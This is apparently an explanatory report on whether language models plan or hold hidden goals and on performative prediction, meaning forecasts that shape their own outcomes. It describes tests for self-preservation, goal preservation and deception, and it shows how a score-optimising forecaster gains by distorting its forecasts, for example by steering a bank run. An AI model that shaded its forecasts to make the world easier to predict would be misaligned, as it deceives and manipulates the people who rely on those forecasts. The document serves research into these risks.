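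Two candidate rhymes were active at once in Claude 3.5 Haiku, as one would expect if the model were comparing alternatives, but this doesn't show that it has a procedure for scoring them. The goal of finishing on a rhyme came from the prompt. The model had also gone through post-training, so we can't tell from this result whether prediction alone would have produced this planning. Anthropic says the method gives insight into only part of what happens inside the model.

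Nainani and colleagues gave the same first line to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller open model from Google. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The rhyme works, but no feature met their criteria for planning. The features that led to "habit" responded to sounds such as "et" and to words about compulsion such as "must", and they affected the output only at the last word. A model can therefore produce a good rhyme without planning it.

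Hanna and Ameisen looked for signs that models prepare rhymes in advance, using versions of Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 985 opening lines and had it write a second line for each. The largest produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. Its features suggest that, near the end of the second line, the model simply looks back to the end of the first line and copies the sound it needs.

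To test for forward planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and amplified those for another sound. The larger models then ended the second line on the new sound about 40% of the time. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original second line and the altered one, then had the model finish each while they kept steering it towards the new rhyme. The model reached the new rhyme about equally often from both, which suggests that the altered wording had not prepared for it. The 14-billion-parameter model did sometimes prepare a few words ahead. When the researchers amplified a feature for "dream" in ordinary stories, it could write "had a recurring dream". But only about 10% of its altered stories contained the chosen word, made sense and had wording adapted to that word.

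In the widest comparison, *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 more. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than probes at the words that followed. They then ran each model on two versions of a first line that differed in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one run into the other at a single point. After one successful swap, the model ended the "fright" couplet with "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear".

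Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break. Copying its activations there, at layer 33 of 62, switched the rhyme in 63% of samples. The same change had little or no effect in the other 13 models. In Llama-3.1-70B, copying the activations of the first line's last word switched the rhyme up to 86% of the time, so the model seems to look back at that word when it rhymes. The probes had found rhyme information at the line break in Llama too, but the model didn't rely on it. Ma and Rui add that a 2026 study by Maar and colleagues, using a different kind of intervention, found the same reliance on the last word in most open models up to 30 billion parameters.

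In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one position in the text to another. Copying only what those heads carried from the last word to the line break switched the rhyme 57% of the time. These results come from five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, so the percentages are rough. They concern only forward planning, because Ma and Rui measured whether the rhyme changed, not whether the words before it prepared for it. Size does not explain which models use the line break, since a Llama model more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B does not use it.

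### Picking the article before the noun

Experiments on much shorter plans give clearer results. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant" and "a" if it will be "bookkeeper". Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Small models made a similar mistake with numbers. Told that four of five dogs had left, they could work out that one remained but wrote "there are 1 dog".

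Inside the larger models, features for "accountant" were active before the article, and they activated other features that favour "an". Setting the "accountant" features to zero in cases where a model had correctly chosen "an" made that choice less likely. Multiplying them by five in cases where a model had failed to choose it sharply raised the probability of "an". Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

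Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" feature pushes directly towards "an" because the words often occur together. They held the model's other features fixed while they changed the planning features. The effect became much weaker, so most of the influence seems to pass through intermediate features.

These models meet both conditions over a distance of two words. The experiment doesn't show that they compare "accountant" with "bookkeeper", and the noun comes from the meaning of the sentence.

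Hanna and Ameisen traced these mechanisms in instruction-tuned models, but ran both tests on the base versions too. Base models with at least 1.7 billion parameters were slightly better than their instruction-tuned versions at choosing "an". The instruction-tuned models did far better on "is" and "are". The results for "an" suggest that prediction alone can teach this much planning, although Hanna and Ameisen did not examine the base models' internals to confirm that they work the same way.

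Hanna and Ameisen also offer a reason why longer plans are rare, drawn partly from *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*. In pre-training, a network that predicts "a" before "accountant" is penalised only once, because the training text then supplies the correct "an". A model writing its own text would have to continue from its own "a" and end up with either bad grammar or a different profession. They suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output may create more pressure to plan than pre-training does. If so, planning in a deployed assistant could come largely from training that a pure predictor never receives.

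### Competing plans in a base model

Nainani and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a base model and its instruction-tuned counterpart, using Gemma-2-2B and short Python exercises. They counted the model as planning for a later symbol if suppressing that symbol's features early on changed the next token, changed at least one token in between, and removed the symbol from the answer. They called the behavior improvisation if suppression had an effect only immediately before the symbol appeared.

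Of 60 exercises that the instruction-tuned model had solved, 13 were classified as planning and 11 as improvisation. The other 36 got neither label, partly because the symbol often already appeared in the prompt or because suppression reduced the output to nonsense. The base model solved all 11 improvised exercises but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. This suggests a specific weakness in planning, but the planned exercises may have been harder. The instruction-tuned model's perfect score can't rule this out, because only exercises it had solved were included.

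In one exercise, the base model had to write a formula for the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers. The correct formula is n(n+1)(n+2)/6, which gives 10 for three layers. Before writing its formula, the model had active features for "2", which appears in the correct formula, and for a minus sign. The minus-sign features led it to write 1+2(n−1), which gives 5 for three layers. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote the correct formula.

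This is good evidence that a base model can represent two incompatible continuations at once. Whether it compares them is less clear, since it could produce the wrong one simply because that continuation's features are stronger. The target was a formula the exercise had asked for, so there is no sign that the model had a goal from any other source. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning that the base model already does. Their evidence is a handful of cases in one small model, and they note that some of the features they relied on also responded to unrelated things.

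### Keeping track of an unused route

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a predictor retains information about a correct answer that it doesn't give. They trained small transformers from scratch, so no instruction tuning or reinforcement learning complicates the result. In one task, the network had to write out a route between two points on a map, given a list of pairs of connected points in random order. Each map had two correct routes that shared no intermediate points, and a decoy.

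The researchers compressed the network's activations into a small set of codes, then measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. On short routes, when the network answered correctly, its activations before the answer carried 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct route as about the decoy. On longer routes, the ratio was 1.45, and accuracy fell from 92% to 60%.

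For short routes, the activations also contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues think the network may work backwards from the destination, as a person might. In a separate task of predicting strings from an artificial grammar, information about later tokens fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. How far ahead a network computes therefore seems to depend on what the task requires.

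Of all these studies, this one comes closest to showing a pure predictor that considers alternatives. But a network could hold information about both routes without ranking them, by marking every point that leads to the destination. Mutual information also shows only a statistical association, and the study did not change the activations to test whether the network used its information about the other route.

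Every map had the same start, labelled 1, and the same destination, labelled 2, so the experiment also cannot show whether the network reads its goal from the prompt or always plots a route to point 2. As with the maze whose doors were all red, only a test with a different destination could distinguish these possibilities.

### Whether any network had a goal of its own

None of these experiments found a goal, other than prediction itself, that stayed the same when the text changed. They were poorly suited to finding one, because each time the researchers chose a text that called for a particular word, symbol or route and then looked for a representation of it. A lasting goal might not correspond to any single word.

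Hanna and Ameisen discuss how to look for a hidden goal. A researcher would pick a broad action, such as refusing a request or making a suggestion, find the corresponding pattern of activations, and trace what caused it. They didn't try this, and they consider models of the size they studied too weak for the more complex kinds of planning. The search would also have to find the same cause when the model plays a different character.

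Their results give some reason to doubt that small predictors have such a goal. The models used different mechanisms for articles and rhymes, and could handle one task without the other. A lasting goal would be more worrying in a network with a general-purpose planner that could pursue it in any text, but the Qwen-3 models seem to have separate mechanisms for separate tasks.

This evidence may not carry over to the strongest AI systems of late 2026. The largest open model in these studies has 70 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024. In the Qwen-3 family, larger models planned better. The most capable current systems have also had extensive reinforcement learning, so if one of them had a lasting goal, that training alone could explain it.

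### Behavioural tests

Researchers can also look for aims without examining the network's internals, by finding situations in which a predictor and an agent should behave differently. One proposed test fills a prompt with examples of the model behaving badly and then has the model continue the text. An agent that cares about behaving well should do so regardless of the examples, while a predictor should treat them as evidence that the text features a badly behaved character and continue the bad behavior.

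Suppose a predictor starts with a 1% probability that the assistant in the text is a bad one, which misbehaves 90% of the time, and a 99% probability that it is a good one, which misbehaves 1% of the time. After one example of misbehaviour, the probability of a bad assistant rises to about 48%. After two it is about 99%, so the predictor should predict more misbehaviour. If the starting probability were one in ten million, two examples would leave it below 0.1%, and it would take five to push it above 99%. A model that keeps behaving well after a few bad examples may therefore be a predictor with a very low starting probability of a bad assistant. Testers would need to keep adding examples to see whether its behaviour changes.

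A shift towards bad behaviour doesn't prove that the model is a predictor either, because an agent that wanted to please its user might conclude from the examples that the user likes bad behaviour.

In a related test, the model reads a prompt in which someone speeds up a program through small, local edits that can't break anything important, and has to supply more edits. A predictor should keep to small edits, because the person in the text would. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to make programs fast would be harder to limit to such edits, and might rewrite the whole program.

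Hubinger and colleagues list many more tests in "Markers of agentic behavior", an appendix to their 2023 conditioning paper. Most of them involve something the model might care about, such as being helpful. The table shows some examples.

| Marker | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Asks what the model would do if humans wanted to shut it down |
| Goal preservation | Says that humans are about to change its goal and asks how it would respond |
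| Resource acquisition | Asks whether it wants money |
| Long time horizon | Says that an unhelpful answer now will lead to much more helpfulness later |
| Deception | Says that developers will modify it unless it answers unhelpfully |
| Coordination with copies | Puts it in a prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does) against itself |

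The answers are hard to interpret because a base model asked "Do you want money?" will predict a likely reply, and most people would say yes. Hubinger and colleagues therefore propose comparing models with humans on the same questions. A model that seems much more agentic than people is probably not just predicting an ordinary person, though it could be predicting an unusually ambitious one. They also warn that the tests can't rule out a deceptive model, but might pick up early signs before a model learns to hide them. Testers also have to use questions that the developers haven't trained the model to answer, since training can produce almost any reply.

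Hubinger and colleagues cite *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez and colleagues, 2022) as an initial study of whether such markers increase with model size and with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a related coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues, the base model mostly lacked the post-trained model's bias, but the experiment tested only one preference in one family of models.

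Another test in the appendix checks whether a model accounts for the effects of its own forecasts. The tester tells the model that people will try to do whatever it says, then asks which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. The tester then repeats the question but says that people will ignore the answer. If the model names simpler experiments only when told that people will act on its answer, it may be choosing forecasts that are easy to fulfill.

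## When a forecast changes the outcome: fixed points and scoring rules

A performative prediction is a forecast that changes the probability of what it predicts. For example, announcing that a city may run short of petrol can make a shortage more likely, because drivers who hear the forecast fill their tanks. A forecast of a 30% chance of rain is not performative, because announcing it does not change that chance.

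A reaction function, f, describes the effect. If a forecaster announces the probability p, the event then has the real probability f(p). For rain, f(p) is the same number whatever p is. For petrol, suppose a shortage has a 20% chance when the forecaster announces 0%, and every ten points added to the announcement add five points to the real chance. Then

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p

If the forecaster announces 80%, the real chance becomes 60%, so the forecast is too high. Announcing 40% makes the real chance 40%, so that forecast is correct. A forecast p that is still correct after people react to it, so that f(p) = p, is a fixed point of f, or a self-fulfilling prediction. The only fixed point in this example is 40%.

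In pre-training the reaction function is always flat, as it is for rain. The difficulty arises when a predictor forecasts future events for people who will read the forecasts and act on them.

### Forecasts that moved outcomes

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He illustrated it with an invented run on a bank, but real bank runs fit the idea less well. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) reviews studies of American banks before federal deposit insurance and finds little evidence that runs often made solvent banks fail, although they did force some sound banks to suspend withdrawals. In the 1930s, the banks that failed already differed financially from those that survived.

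Classrooms provide better evidence. Experimenters choose some pupils at random and tell the teacher that these pupils have unusually high potential. In the pooled results of experiments that used IQ tests and in which teachers heard this at the start of the school year, 63% of the chosen pupils scored above the median of the others. The forecast was arbitrary, so the difference must have come from how people behaved once they believed it. Biggs adds that teachers' ordinary expectations are usually accurate, which suggests that large effects of this kind are less common outside experiments.

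A forecast can also help prevent what it describes. In the summer of 2014, a widely noticed projection put the number of Ebola cases at up to 1.4 million by early 2015 if nobody intervened further. The real number was far lower. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*, a collection of cases posted on a discussion forum, quotes a later account that describes the projection as a "call to arms" that helped trigger the international response. How much the forecast contributed to the lower number is uncertain, because nobody can rerun the epidemic without it.

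Such effects are hard to notice in hospital data. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. If a high estimate leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient then dies, the prediction looks correct in the records. A high estimate of readmission risk can instead prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, which makes the prediction look wrong.

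### When a correct public forecast exists

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was generally impossible, because the public reacts to what forecasters publish. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, for economic forecasts, and Herbert Simon, for election forecasts, showed that a forecast can account for the public's reaction to it.

For a single event, the proof is short. Suppose f is continuous, so that a small change in the announcement never makes the real probability jump. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1. The difference f(p) − p is therefore zero or positive at p = 0 and zero or negative at p = 1, so it equals zero at some p from 0 to 1, where f(p) = p. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to forecasts over any finite number of outcomes.

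Without continuity there may be no fixed point. Suppose a government closes schools whenever the announced chance of an epidemic is 50% or higher, and the epidemic has an 80% chance if schools stay open and a 10% chance if they close. No single announcement can then be correct. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster who may randomize can still match forecasts to outcomes on average, however people react, and that an algorithm can find such forecasts efficiently from observed outcomes. Here, the forecaster could announce 49% about 56% of the time and 50% otherwise, so that the average announcement and the frequency of epidemics are both about 49%. This is a weak kind of correctness because the epidemic follows the first announcement 80% of the time and the second only 10% of the time. Perdomo's result also covers stricter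 checks, which compare forecasts with outcomes separately for different groups and different forecasts.

A more common difficulty is that several different forecasts may each come true if published. Simon noticed this in elections. Suppose a candidate would win 52% of the vote if nobody published a poll, and voters like to back a winner. Publishing 55% might produce 55%, and publishing 44% might produce 44%. Either forecast would be correct, but the second would make the candidate lose.

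Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks an AI system how likely her company is to succeed. Investors will see the answer, and it will affect how much money the company raises and how hard everybody works. If the system announces 0.1, the chance of success becomes 0.1. The same is true of 0.9 and 0.8, though 0.8 is an unstable fixed point.

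All three answers are honest, so requiring honesty does not determine which one the system should give. Scoring them does not give a sensible choice either. At a fixed point p, the expected log loss is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), or about 0.33 nats for 0.1, 0.50 for 0.8 and 0.33 for 0.9. Log loss therefore penalizes 0.8, because an 80% chance leaves more uncertainty than a 90% or a 10% chance, but it gives the same score to a company that will probably fail and one that will probably succeed.

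Heitzig concludes that choosing among fixed points is itself an act. Whatever rule it uses, the system makes a decision about the founder's future for reasons she never gave it. Heitzig proposes that the system report a set of probabilities, so that it doesn't have to choose.

### When a false announcement gets the best score

A forecaster that optimizes its score may do better with an incorrect forecast than with a correct one, even when there is only one fixed point.

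Take the petrol forecast again, and suppose the forecaster's penalty is the squared error, which is (1 − p)² if the shortage happens and p² if it doesn't. Averaging over the two outcomes gives

expected loss = f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = 0.2 + 0.1p

The honest announcement of 0.4 has an expected loss of 0.24. A forecaster gets the lowest expected loss, 0.20, by announcing a zero chance of a shortage, even though a shortage then happens 20% of the time.

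The reason is that the expected squared error has two parts. One is (f(p) − p)², the penalty for announcing the wrong probability. The other is f(p)(1 − f(p)), which measures how uncertain the event is and is largest when the chance is 50%.

| Announced chance | Real chance | Penalty for the wrong probability | Penalty for uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
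| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

For an event that nobody can influence, the uncertainty penalty is fixed, so the forecaster can only reduce the error penalty, by being honest. Once announcements affect the event, the forecaster can also reduce the uncertainty penalty by making the event easier to predict. In this example, announcing 0 raises the error penalty by 0.04 but lowers the uncertainty penalty by 0.08.

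The false reassurance happens to help drivers, since it halves the chance of a shortage, but the score doesn't measure this benefit, and a small change in the numbers reverses it. If f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the expected loss is 0.3 − 0.1p. The honest announcement is now 0.6, but the best-scoring one is that a shortage is certain, which raises the chance of a shortage to 80%.

Log loss rules out such extreme claims, because it gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who announces 0% for something that then happens. But it can still reward a dishonest forecast. With f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the best announcement under log loss is about 0.18, which makes the chance of a shortage about 29%. The expected loss is about 0.64 nats, compared with 0.67 for the honest forecast of 0.4.

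Myopia does not remove the incentive to distort a prediction, because the forecaster's score improves on that same prediction. This does not show that a particular training method would find the best-scoring announcement.

### How general the problem is

Most work on scoring rules assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes.

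In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a report honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the report is out, so honest reports are the same thing as fixed points. They proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one under which only the honest report is best when forecasts have no influence, there is some reaction function for which a dishonest report scores better than the honest one. This holds even when any change in the forecast moves the real probability by a smaller amount, so that there is exactly one fixed point.

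Such cases are not rare. Oesterheld and colleagues also considered a smooth reaction function drawn at random. Under mild assumptions, the probability that the best-scoring report is a fixed point is zero, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

In the petrol example, if the forecaster lowers the forecast from the honest 0.4 to 0.39, the real chance falls to 0.395. The resulting error of 0.005 adds only 0.000025 to the expected penalty, because the error is squared, while the penalty for uncertainty falls by about 0.001, some forty times as much. Some small shift away from the honest forecast therefore nearly always improves the expected score. The exceptions require a coincidence, such as a reaction function that is flat exactly at the fixed point or, under squared error, a fixed point at exactly 50%, where a small shift in the real chance hardly changes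 the uncertainty.

Oesterheld and colleagues give another example that shows how this can break a tie between good and bad outcomes. A newspaper's AI system announces the probability p of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The real probability is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. As with the founder, log loss gives the same 0.33 to the honest announcements of 0.1 and 0.9. Now let the forecaster shade its reports. On the calm side, the best it can do is to announce about 5.5%, for an expected loss of 0.30. On the other side it can announce about 97%, after which the run happens about 94% of the time, for a loss of 0.25. The reaction function is steeper near 0.9 than near 0.1, so an exaggerated forecast there does more to remove uncertainty. The best score in this example goes to the announcement that all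 but guarantees the run.

### Whether a better scoring rule can restore honesty

The size of the distortion depends on the scoring rule as well as on how strongly people react. For a yes-or-no event, the bound that Oesterheld and colleagues derived comes to

|p − f(p)| ≤ s × |G′(p) / G″(p)|

where p is the best-scoring announcement and s is the slope of f at p. G(p) is the average score that an honest forecaster would get on an event with a fixed probability p, with higher scores being better. G′, its slope, measures how much the forecaster gains when the event becomes a little more likely, so it represents the reward for influence. G″, its curvature, measures how quickly the penalty for misreporting grows. For squared error the ratio is p − 0.5, so the gap between the announced and real chance is at most the slope times the announcement's distance from 50%. With a slope of 0.5, the gap can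 be as large as 25 percentage points. In the petrol example it is 20.

The formula shows that we can shrink the gap by choosing a score whose curvature is large compared with its slope everywhere. An exponential score, G(p) = e^(Kp), works because the ratio of slope to curvature is 1/K at every p, so a large enough K makes the gap as small as we like. With K = 50, the petrol forecaster's best announcement is 0.42, and the real chance is then 0.41. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, for yes-or-no events with a known limit on how strongly people react, some scoring rule of this kind can always make the best report as close to honest as desired.

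The remedy makes the penalty for a small misreport proportional to e^(50p), so the penalty is about four thousand times as large near two-thirds as near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy in one range and a few cents in another, and they expect that an AI model trained this way might forecast much worse where the penalties are small. They also proved that every proper scoring rule that achieves the same accuracy has this imbalance, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted gap shrinks.

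Such a rule would also leave the founder's problem unsolved. Because G(p) rises with p, the rule favours the highest fixed point, 0.9, while a mirror-image rule would favour 0.1. A designer could use this to favour success, but only if they already knew which answer was good. The forecaster would still have a reason to prefer one future over another, even though its reports were nearly honest.

The remedy fails for events with three or more possible outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small for every reaction function of a given strength, and that for weak reactions the unavoidable gap grows at least in proportion to the strength. Most forecasts of interest involve such events, from elections with three candidates to the next word of a text.

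To see how large the gaps might be, they simulated forecasts over five outcomes, using randomly generated linear reaction functions and a quadratic score, which is equivalent to squared error. In the 948 runs that finished, the average distance between the best-scoring report and the real probabilities was 0.10, roughly the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of the runs it was above 0.138. The effect therefore need not be negligible, but because the reaction functions were invented, the figures don't show how large it would be for real forecasts.

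Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating yes-or-no events, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model that includes audits.

### What repeated retraining converges to

The same problem arises in machine learning. A bank that charges risky borrowers more interest may cause some of them to default, so the data it collects depend on the model it uses. The usual response is to retrain the model periodically on new data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues analyzed the effects of repeated retraining in *Performative Prediction* (2020).

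They write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use that model. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's loss on a data point Z, the performative risk is the average loss of a model on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. This is the best-scoring announcement from the earlier examples, extended to a whole model. A model θ* is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that it brings about itself:

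θ* minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, with Z drawn from D(θ*)

The test for optimality scores each model on the data its own predictions produce, so a model can score better by making the world easier to predict. The test for stability holds the data fixed and checks whether another model would fit them better. For a single forecast with a strictly proper score, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out. In the petrol example, 0.4 is stable and 0 is optimal.

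Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin. The model sees which way the coin leans and forecasts a 50% + θ chance of that side. The real chance is 50% + μ + εθ, where μ is the coin's own bias and εθ is the effect of the forecast. Under squared error, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model forecasts 75%, which matches the real chance. The optimal model has a lower expected loss, even though it forecasts 83% and the real chance is 77%.

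Retraining means fitting each new model to the data that the previous one produced:

θ(t+1) minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, with Z drawn from D(θ(t))

For a single forecast, this means announcing the frequency that followed the last announcement. Starting from 0, the petrol forecaster announces 0.2, then 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, halving the gap to 0.4 each time. So in this example retraining leads to the honest forecast, even though 0 scores better.

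Perdomo and colleagues proved that this happens more generally if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, it curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola) and the data do not react too strongly to changes in the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the condition as ε < γ/β, where ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model, γ is the strength of the loss's curvature and β is its smoothness constant. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For petrol and squared error, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves each round.

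If people react too strongly, retraining may never settle. Suppose a navigation service announces the chance p that a road will be clear, and drivers crowd onto roads they expect to be clear, so that the actual chance is f(p) = 1 − p. After announcing 0.2, the service finds the road clear 80% of the time and announces 0.8. It then finds the road clear 20% of the time and goes back to 0.2. Retraining reaches the fixed point at 0.5 only if it starts there.

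When there are several fixed points, the starting forecast determines which one retraining approaches. In the bank example, retraining from an announcement of 0.5 leads down towards 0.1, while retraining from 0.7 leads up towards 0.9. The fixed point at 0.6 repels nearby forecasts, which is presumably what Heitzig means by calling the founder's 0.8 precarious. Retraining therefore doesn't favour the fixed point with the better score, but it can still end in a bank run, depending on the starting forecast.

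### Which of the two to aim for

Researchers have mostly regarded stability as second best to optimality. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) pointed out that stable models can be far from optimal, and developed methods for minimizing performative risk directly. Kehrenberg and colleagues likewise write that whoever deploys a model usually wants the optimal one, and they present stability mainly as an approximation to it. Perdomo and colleagues had shown that, for suitable losses, stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L limits how much the loss can change with the data. In the petrol example this bound is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.4, which is still large enough for one forecast to be honest and the other a flat denial.

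Someone who wants an AI system that only predicts would prefer the performatively stable model to the performatively optimal one. The two differ only because the model influences the outcomes it predicts, so a method that finds the optimal model exploits that influence. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer stable predictions for this reason, because such predictions are honest and the forecaster reaches them without selecting a fixed point for its score.

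Stability alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Suppose an event always happens with exactly the probability the forecaster announces, so that f(p) = p. Every announcement is honest and stable. Announcing 50% makes the event a coin flip and gives the highest possible expected squared error, 0.25, while announcing 0% or 100% makes the outcome certain and the error zero. Perdomo proved in the 2025 paper that a predictor can pass every such test of agreement between forecasts and outcomes while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. He concludes that researchers need to rethink what a good prediction is when the prediction affects the outcome. A low loss measures predictability, and an honest forecast can correctly predict a bad outcome, so people still need to judge which outcomes they want.

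Checking that a model is stable is also easier than checking that it is optimal. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a stable model only has to be the best fit to the data it produces, whereas proving that a model is optimal means comparing it with every alternative on the data that alternative would produce. Finding the optimal model is usually much harder too, because it requires knowing how the world would react to models that nobody has deployed.

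Little of this theory has been tested on real data. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has mapped how real people respond to a whole range of deployed models. Such a study would be slow, expensive and in some settings unethical. Most experiments take an ordinary dataset and add an invented rule for how people react. A few studies with real data cover the simpler case in which a forecast about one person changes only that person's outcome, as when a school gives extra help to a pupil predicted to drop out.

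## Which training methods reward a predictor for influencing the world

*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a short story by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, is about self-fulfilling forecasts. Its characters are building a machine that learns to predict everything it can by reducing its prediction error, and they argue about what it will do once people rely on it. If it predicts that stocks will rise, they will rise. An intern points out that several predictions might each come true if the machine announced them, so it will have to choose among them somehow. A mathematician answers that training only moves the machine's outputs towards what it has observed, so they may cycle without ever settling on a self-fulfilling prediction. An economist compares the training process to a prediction market, where a trader can profit by causing the surprise he has bet on. Demski has since explained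 that he did not confidently endorse any character's view, and that the ending partly meant that none of them had got it right.

Whether a predictor is rewarded for influencing the world depends on how it is trained. A training method rewards influence if it makes an output more likely because of what happened after the system produced that output. Demski makes a similar distinction between training a predictor, where each update moves the system towards the output it should have given, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a reward.

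### Why an easily predicted future gets no extra weight

A writer on AI safety who uses the name interstice made the intern's argument in detail. In interstice's example, a model learns to predict the feed from a camera in an AI laboratory. The staff consult it when they decide whom to hire or what to research, so its predictions affect later footage. Bob suspects his colleague Alice of plotting against him and asks the model what she will do. If it predicts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace with her and she does. interstice argued that the model would learn to output whichever future was easier to predict. At the extreme, it might find a speech that makes everybody who hears it behave in a very predictable way.

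A commenter objected that an ordinary learning procedure would not make this choice, and wrote one out:

1. Start with any forecast.
2. Sample about a million outcomes from a world in which people receive that forecast.
3. Move the forecast 1% of the way towards the one that would have been correct for those outcomes.
4. Repeat about ten thousand times.

In the commenter's example, two forecasts were stable. Starting from 0.5, the procedure moved to 0.505 and eventually came very close to 1, although the other stable forecast had a lower expected loss. Each step only computes which forecast would have been right last time, without comparing the losses of the two stable forecasts.

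interstice replied that a neural network might differ, because the search for a consistent prediction would happen inside the network, where training would shape it to reduce the loss like everything else. But interstice later withdrew the whole argument, for the following reason.

Suppose the model produces one possible future at a time, and whichever future it produces comes about. It produces future A 70% of the time and future B 30% of the time, so the new training data contain A and B in those proportions. Suppose also that B is easier to predict. Once the model knows which future it is in, the remaining details cost 2 nats for A and only 0.5 for B. The average loss is then

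0.61 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 2.16

where 0.61 is the cost of not knowing which future will occur. A model that always produced B would have a loss of only 0.5. Gradient descent does not move towards that model. When A occurs, the update raises the log-odds of A by an amount proportional to 0.3, the probability the model had wrongly given to B. When B occurs, the update lowers the log-odds of A by an amount proportional to 0.7. A occurs 70% of the time and B 30%, so the average pushes are 0.7 × 0.3 upwards and 0.3 × 0.7 downwards, which cancel. The losses of 2 and 0.5 do not appear in this sum. They only lead the model to improve its predictions of the details of each future.

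The shares could still change by chance, and interstice expected networks to give more weight to futures that are simpler for them to represent. That bias reflects what networks learn easily and doesn't amount to choosing a future because it lowers the loss.

The balance is also fragile. In a comment on John_Maxwell's post about Predict-O-Matic, Vanessa Kosoy considered a world in which predicting A makes A happen 99% of the time, while predicting B always makes B happen. She argued that a predictor that assumes its forecasts have no effect will end up always predicting B. If it refits completely after each round, A's share shrinks by 1% of its current value each time, falling from 70% to about 26% after a hundred rounds and to less than 1% after about 420. The predictor would still end up predicting B even if B's details were much harder to predict, because training on outcomes that the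 model's predictions have influenced favours predictions that reliably make themselves true.

### Five training methods compared

| Training method | What each update uses | Does it credit influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient training on a fixed dataset | Data that existed before the model made its predictions | No |
| Repeated retraining on data the model has affected | Outcomes that followed earlier forecasts, treated as given | No, but the forecasts can drift |
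| Selection among many models by measured accuracy | Each model's overall score | Yes, if a model's forecasts affect the events that determine its score |
| Reinforcement learning on resolved forecasts | The score that followed each forecast | Yes, if people could act on the forecast before the event |
| Reinforcement learning on user approval or task outcomes | The user's rating, or whether the task succeeded | Yes, almost always |

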